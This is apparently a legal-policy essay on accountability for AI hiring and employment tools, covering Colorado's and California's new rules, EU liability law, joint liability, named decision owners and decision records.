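Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

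The remaining duty is mostly to pass on information. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the provider must tell the hotel group what the ranker is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limitations are and how to review its output. It must also give notice of important updates. Requiring disclosure of only known limitations creates a poor incentive, because a provider that never tests for bias has fewer to report. But ordinary discrimination law still applies, so a provider that doesn't test takes a risk.

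Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the group must describe the ranker's part in the decision and explain her rights. She can correct factual mistakes but not "opinions, predictions, scores". She could have her dates of employment corrected if the ranker had misread them, but it read them correctly, so she has to ask for a human review instead.

The definition of that review is one of the best in these laws. The reviewer needs authority to change the result, training, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. She must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the ranker's score. But the group has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 3,000 applicants for 20 jobs will probably say that offering reviews is not commercially reasonable.

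The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a more specific explanation. The group would have to give the applicant her score, identify the data behind it and describe what any human reviewer did. Referring to its "internal standards" would not be enough. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would have to obtain that firm's documents and make them available to its customers, which would extend what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A provider that withheld a trade secret would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and find another way to supply enough information.

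Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the state also asked the public to choose between two tests for whether a tool influences a decision enough for the law to apply. The state revised the draft on 6 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revision still goes beyond the statute and that businesses need at least twelve months after the final rules to comply. His concern about the timing is reasonable, since employers may get the final text only weeks before they have to follow it. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding.

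The law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the furniture company had dismissed its delivery clerk in Denver, it would probably have argued that its assistant only summarised her file. Her lawyer could reply that the search behind the summary ranked 31 documents and discarded 26, and that the ranking influenced the outcome. The exclusion makes sense for a program that shortens meeting notes, but it also covers the step that discarded most of the evidence in the clerk's favour.

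Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform and review, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough to fund two-fifths of one position. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended.

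### California's three sets of rules

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025, treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, much as Judge Lin did with Workday. Employers must keep the data from such tools for four years. They don't have to test the tools for bias, but a court may consider whether they did.

The state's new privacy rules give applicants more information, but only about some tools. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses below certain thresholds, such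 as about $28 million in annual revenue, are exempt.

In Los Angeles, nobody reads the applications that score below 70, so the rules apply. The hotel group must tell applicants about the ranker in advance and, if the rejected applicant asks, disclose the ranker's output and how the group used it. The group can avoid both duties by having a qualified recruiter consider every application, just as one driver lost his right to an explanation because Uber had interviewed him. Colorado's law avoids this problem by also covering tools that only guide or assist a decision.

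California's rules also let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human, but they make an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The hotel group would have trouble showing that a career break is evidence of someone's ability to run a reception desk.

A third law, California's SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 because of its "overly broad restrictions", according to Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill* (2025). SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reports that one version of the new bill required notice whenever software assisted a decision and let workers sue for damages. The final text requires notice only if the employer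 "primarily relied" on the software, and it leaves enforcement to public officials, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

The surviving duties are substantial. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a human corroborate its output from sources such as personnel files or witness interviews, and can't use the output if the human can't corroborate it. If a case reaches a court or the state's Labor Commissioner, and someone has shown that the employer used the software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam because it lacked similar proof. But an employer that believes it relied mostly on its manager's judgement won't send a notice, so the employee may never learn that the employer has anything to prove.

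### What European liability law leaves out

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused a system's harmful output. Both powers would have helped people who know they were harmed but can't tell how.

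The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). This partly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory.

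The directive doesn't help the applicant in Vienna, however. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim. A patient whose tumour was missed by diagnostic software could use the directive, but most people in the hiring, credit and cheating cases could not, and they depend on discrimination, contract or data protection law.

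### Duties matched to knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI system would remain primarily responsible, but regulators could also act against the companies behind it.

In the hotel case, the provider should be responsible for how the ranker turns a CV into a skills score, because only the provider can inspect that step. The IT staff's employer should be responsible for the weights and the cut-off. Either company could also have prevented the harm with little effort. The group could have run the new weights on last year's applications in an afternoon and compared the men and women who passed. The provider could have added a warning that appeared whenever a customer moved outside the settings it had tested.

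One weakness of the proposal is that a company can reduce its duties by learning less. To address this, a company should be responsible for what it could have found out at reasonable cost as well as for what it knew, following Thompson's rule about ignorance. A provider with thousands of customers can afford more tests than a hotel with one vacancy, so their duties would still differ.

Assigning duties according to what each party knows also leaves out harm that arises only when components interact, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control. If no party has both, someone still has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer for that to be a company that profits from the system than the applicant who was harmed.

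### Joint liability

Suppose a court awards the Denver applicant $100,000 for discrimination and finds the hotel group 70% at fault and the provider 30%. Colorado's new law allocates fault between the two companies and doesn't itself make either liable for the other's share. If the provider has gone bankrupt, she may collect only $70,000. Under joint liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the hotel group, which could then try to recover $30,000 from the provider. The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes joint liability for the harms it covers.

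Joint liability changes who bears the cost when a party is missing and who has to work out which part of the chain caused the harm. The applicant must prove that the process discriminated against her, but the two companies, which have the records and contract she lacks, argue between themselves about whether the model or the weights caused it. An employer that might have to pay for its provider's mistakes would also have a reason to choose an insured provider and demand its test results before buying.

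Providers object that a company with 5% of the fault could pay 100% of the damages if its customer is insolvent. Small providers might not find insurance, which could leave only a few large ones in the market. Some American states limit the problem by imposing joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of fault, often half. A lower threshold, perhaps 20%, would protect minor contributors here while keeping the provider of a faulty ranker jointly liable.

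The stronger company might also use its contract to cancel the right of recovery. Colorado's law deals with this well by voiding any term that makes one company cover the other's liability for its own part in discrimination, though both may still buy insurance. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the aim is to hold each party responsible only in relation to the tool's intended use. A provider is therefore not liable if the customer uses a hiring tool for something the provider never intended or documented.

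Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent could deter its use unless companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. This argument applies more strongly to software that acts on its own across many companies than to a ranker with three weights, because the hotel group can manage its own risk by testing a change before making it.

### A named decision owner

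Even with compensation, the applicant doesn't learn why she was rejected, and the ranker can still reject the next person. Someone has to be able to explain the decision and stop the ranker. The hotel group could name an owner for its hiring process, with the authority to see every setting, demand records from the provider and switch the ranker off. The owner would answer for how the process works, including the parts that the recruiter who signs the rejections can't see.

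British banks already have a similar duty under the Senior Managers Regime. They must allocate responsibilities to named executives, and the regulator can act against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. According to a review for the UK's financial regulator, quoted by Reed and colleagues, there will still be a gap between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible person.

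The strongest objection to naming an owner is that she is easy to blame. A company could give the title to a junior personnel officer and make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power over. To prevent this, the rules should require that the owner be senior enough to refuse a purchase or stop a tool without asking permission, and that she be judged on whether she took reasonable steps. The company should remain liable to the applicant whatever the owner did. If the owner asked for money to test the new weights and the board refused, that refusal should count in her favour and against the board.

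A person inside the hotel group also can't order the provider to do anything. Each company would need its own owner, and the contract would have to specify what the companies owe each other. Blycha and colleagues would extend the idea with a registry linking each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check those persons' authority whenever the system acted. The registry could help establish whom to sue, but a company is a legal person too, so an entry reading "Hotel Group Ltd" would not identify anyone who can explain the weights.

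### A record of each decision

An owner can explain only what someone recorded. For the rejected applicant, a useful record would contain the ranker's version, the weights and cut-off, who changed them and when, her three scores, and whether anyone opened her application. For a written summary, it would contain the prompt, any system prompt, the documents the assistant used, its output, and any edits people made before passing it on. In both cases, whoever made the decision would add the reasons for it.

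Software can collect nearly all of this automatically. At 20 kilobytes per record, 3,000 applications would take up 60 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Writing reasons for all 3,000 applicants, however, would take 50 hours at one minute each. The group could write them only for applicants a recruiter considered and a random sample of those the ranker hid, and use the settings and scores to explain the rest.

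The person making a decision should give their own reasons for it at the time. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account that may not be true. A manager can do the same if he writes his reasons after a complaint arrives, or asks an assistant to write them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules by master's student Kerry Thornhill, proposes recording what human reviewers actually considered. Such a record is easier to check than a reviewer's stated reasons, which matter little if the log shows that he opened a 50-page file for eight seconds.

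That example also shows why staff may dislike the idea. A log detailed enough to expose a careless reviewer also lets the employer time every employee's work. The files may contain health details, or messages that colleagues never expected anyone to keep. An employer can reduce these risks by storing a reference to each document instead of another copy, deleting the records on a fixed date, and opening them only for a complaint, an audit or a court order. It should also keep them out of routine performance reviews, or reviewers will learn to leave files open without reading them so that they look thorough.

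The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for someone who first has to discover that software rejected her and then find a lawyer. Keeping them for three years, as in Colorado, is safer for her but exposes more people if someone steals the data. The employer could delete most of the detail after a year and keep the settings, scores and outcomes for longer, because she would need those to show that a change of weights excluded her.

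Companies may also fear creating evidence against themselves, and some will try to route the records through their lawyers, as Workday did with its bias tests. A legal duty to keep an ordinary operating log would make that harder, because privilege generally protects legal advice and not routine business records. Providers would bear part of the cost of complying, and Seyfarth expects that the traceability in Colorado's draft rules may require new commitments from them. An employer is in the best position to ask for those commitments before it signs the contract. If a provider never logged its version numbers, it can't supply them after the ranker has rejected its first 3,000 applicants.
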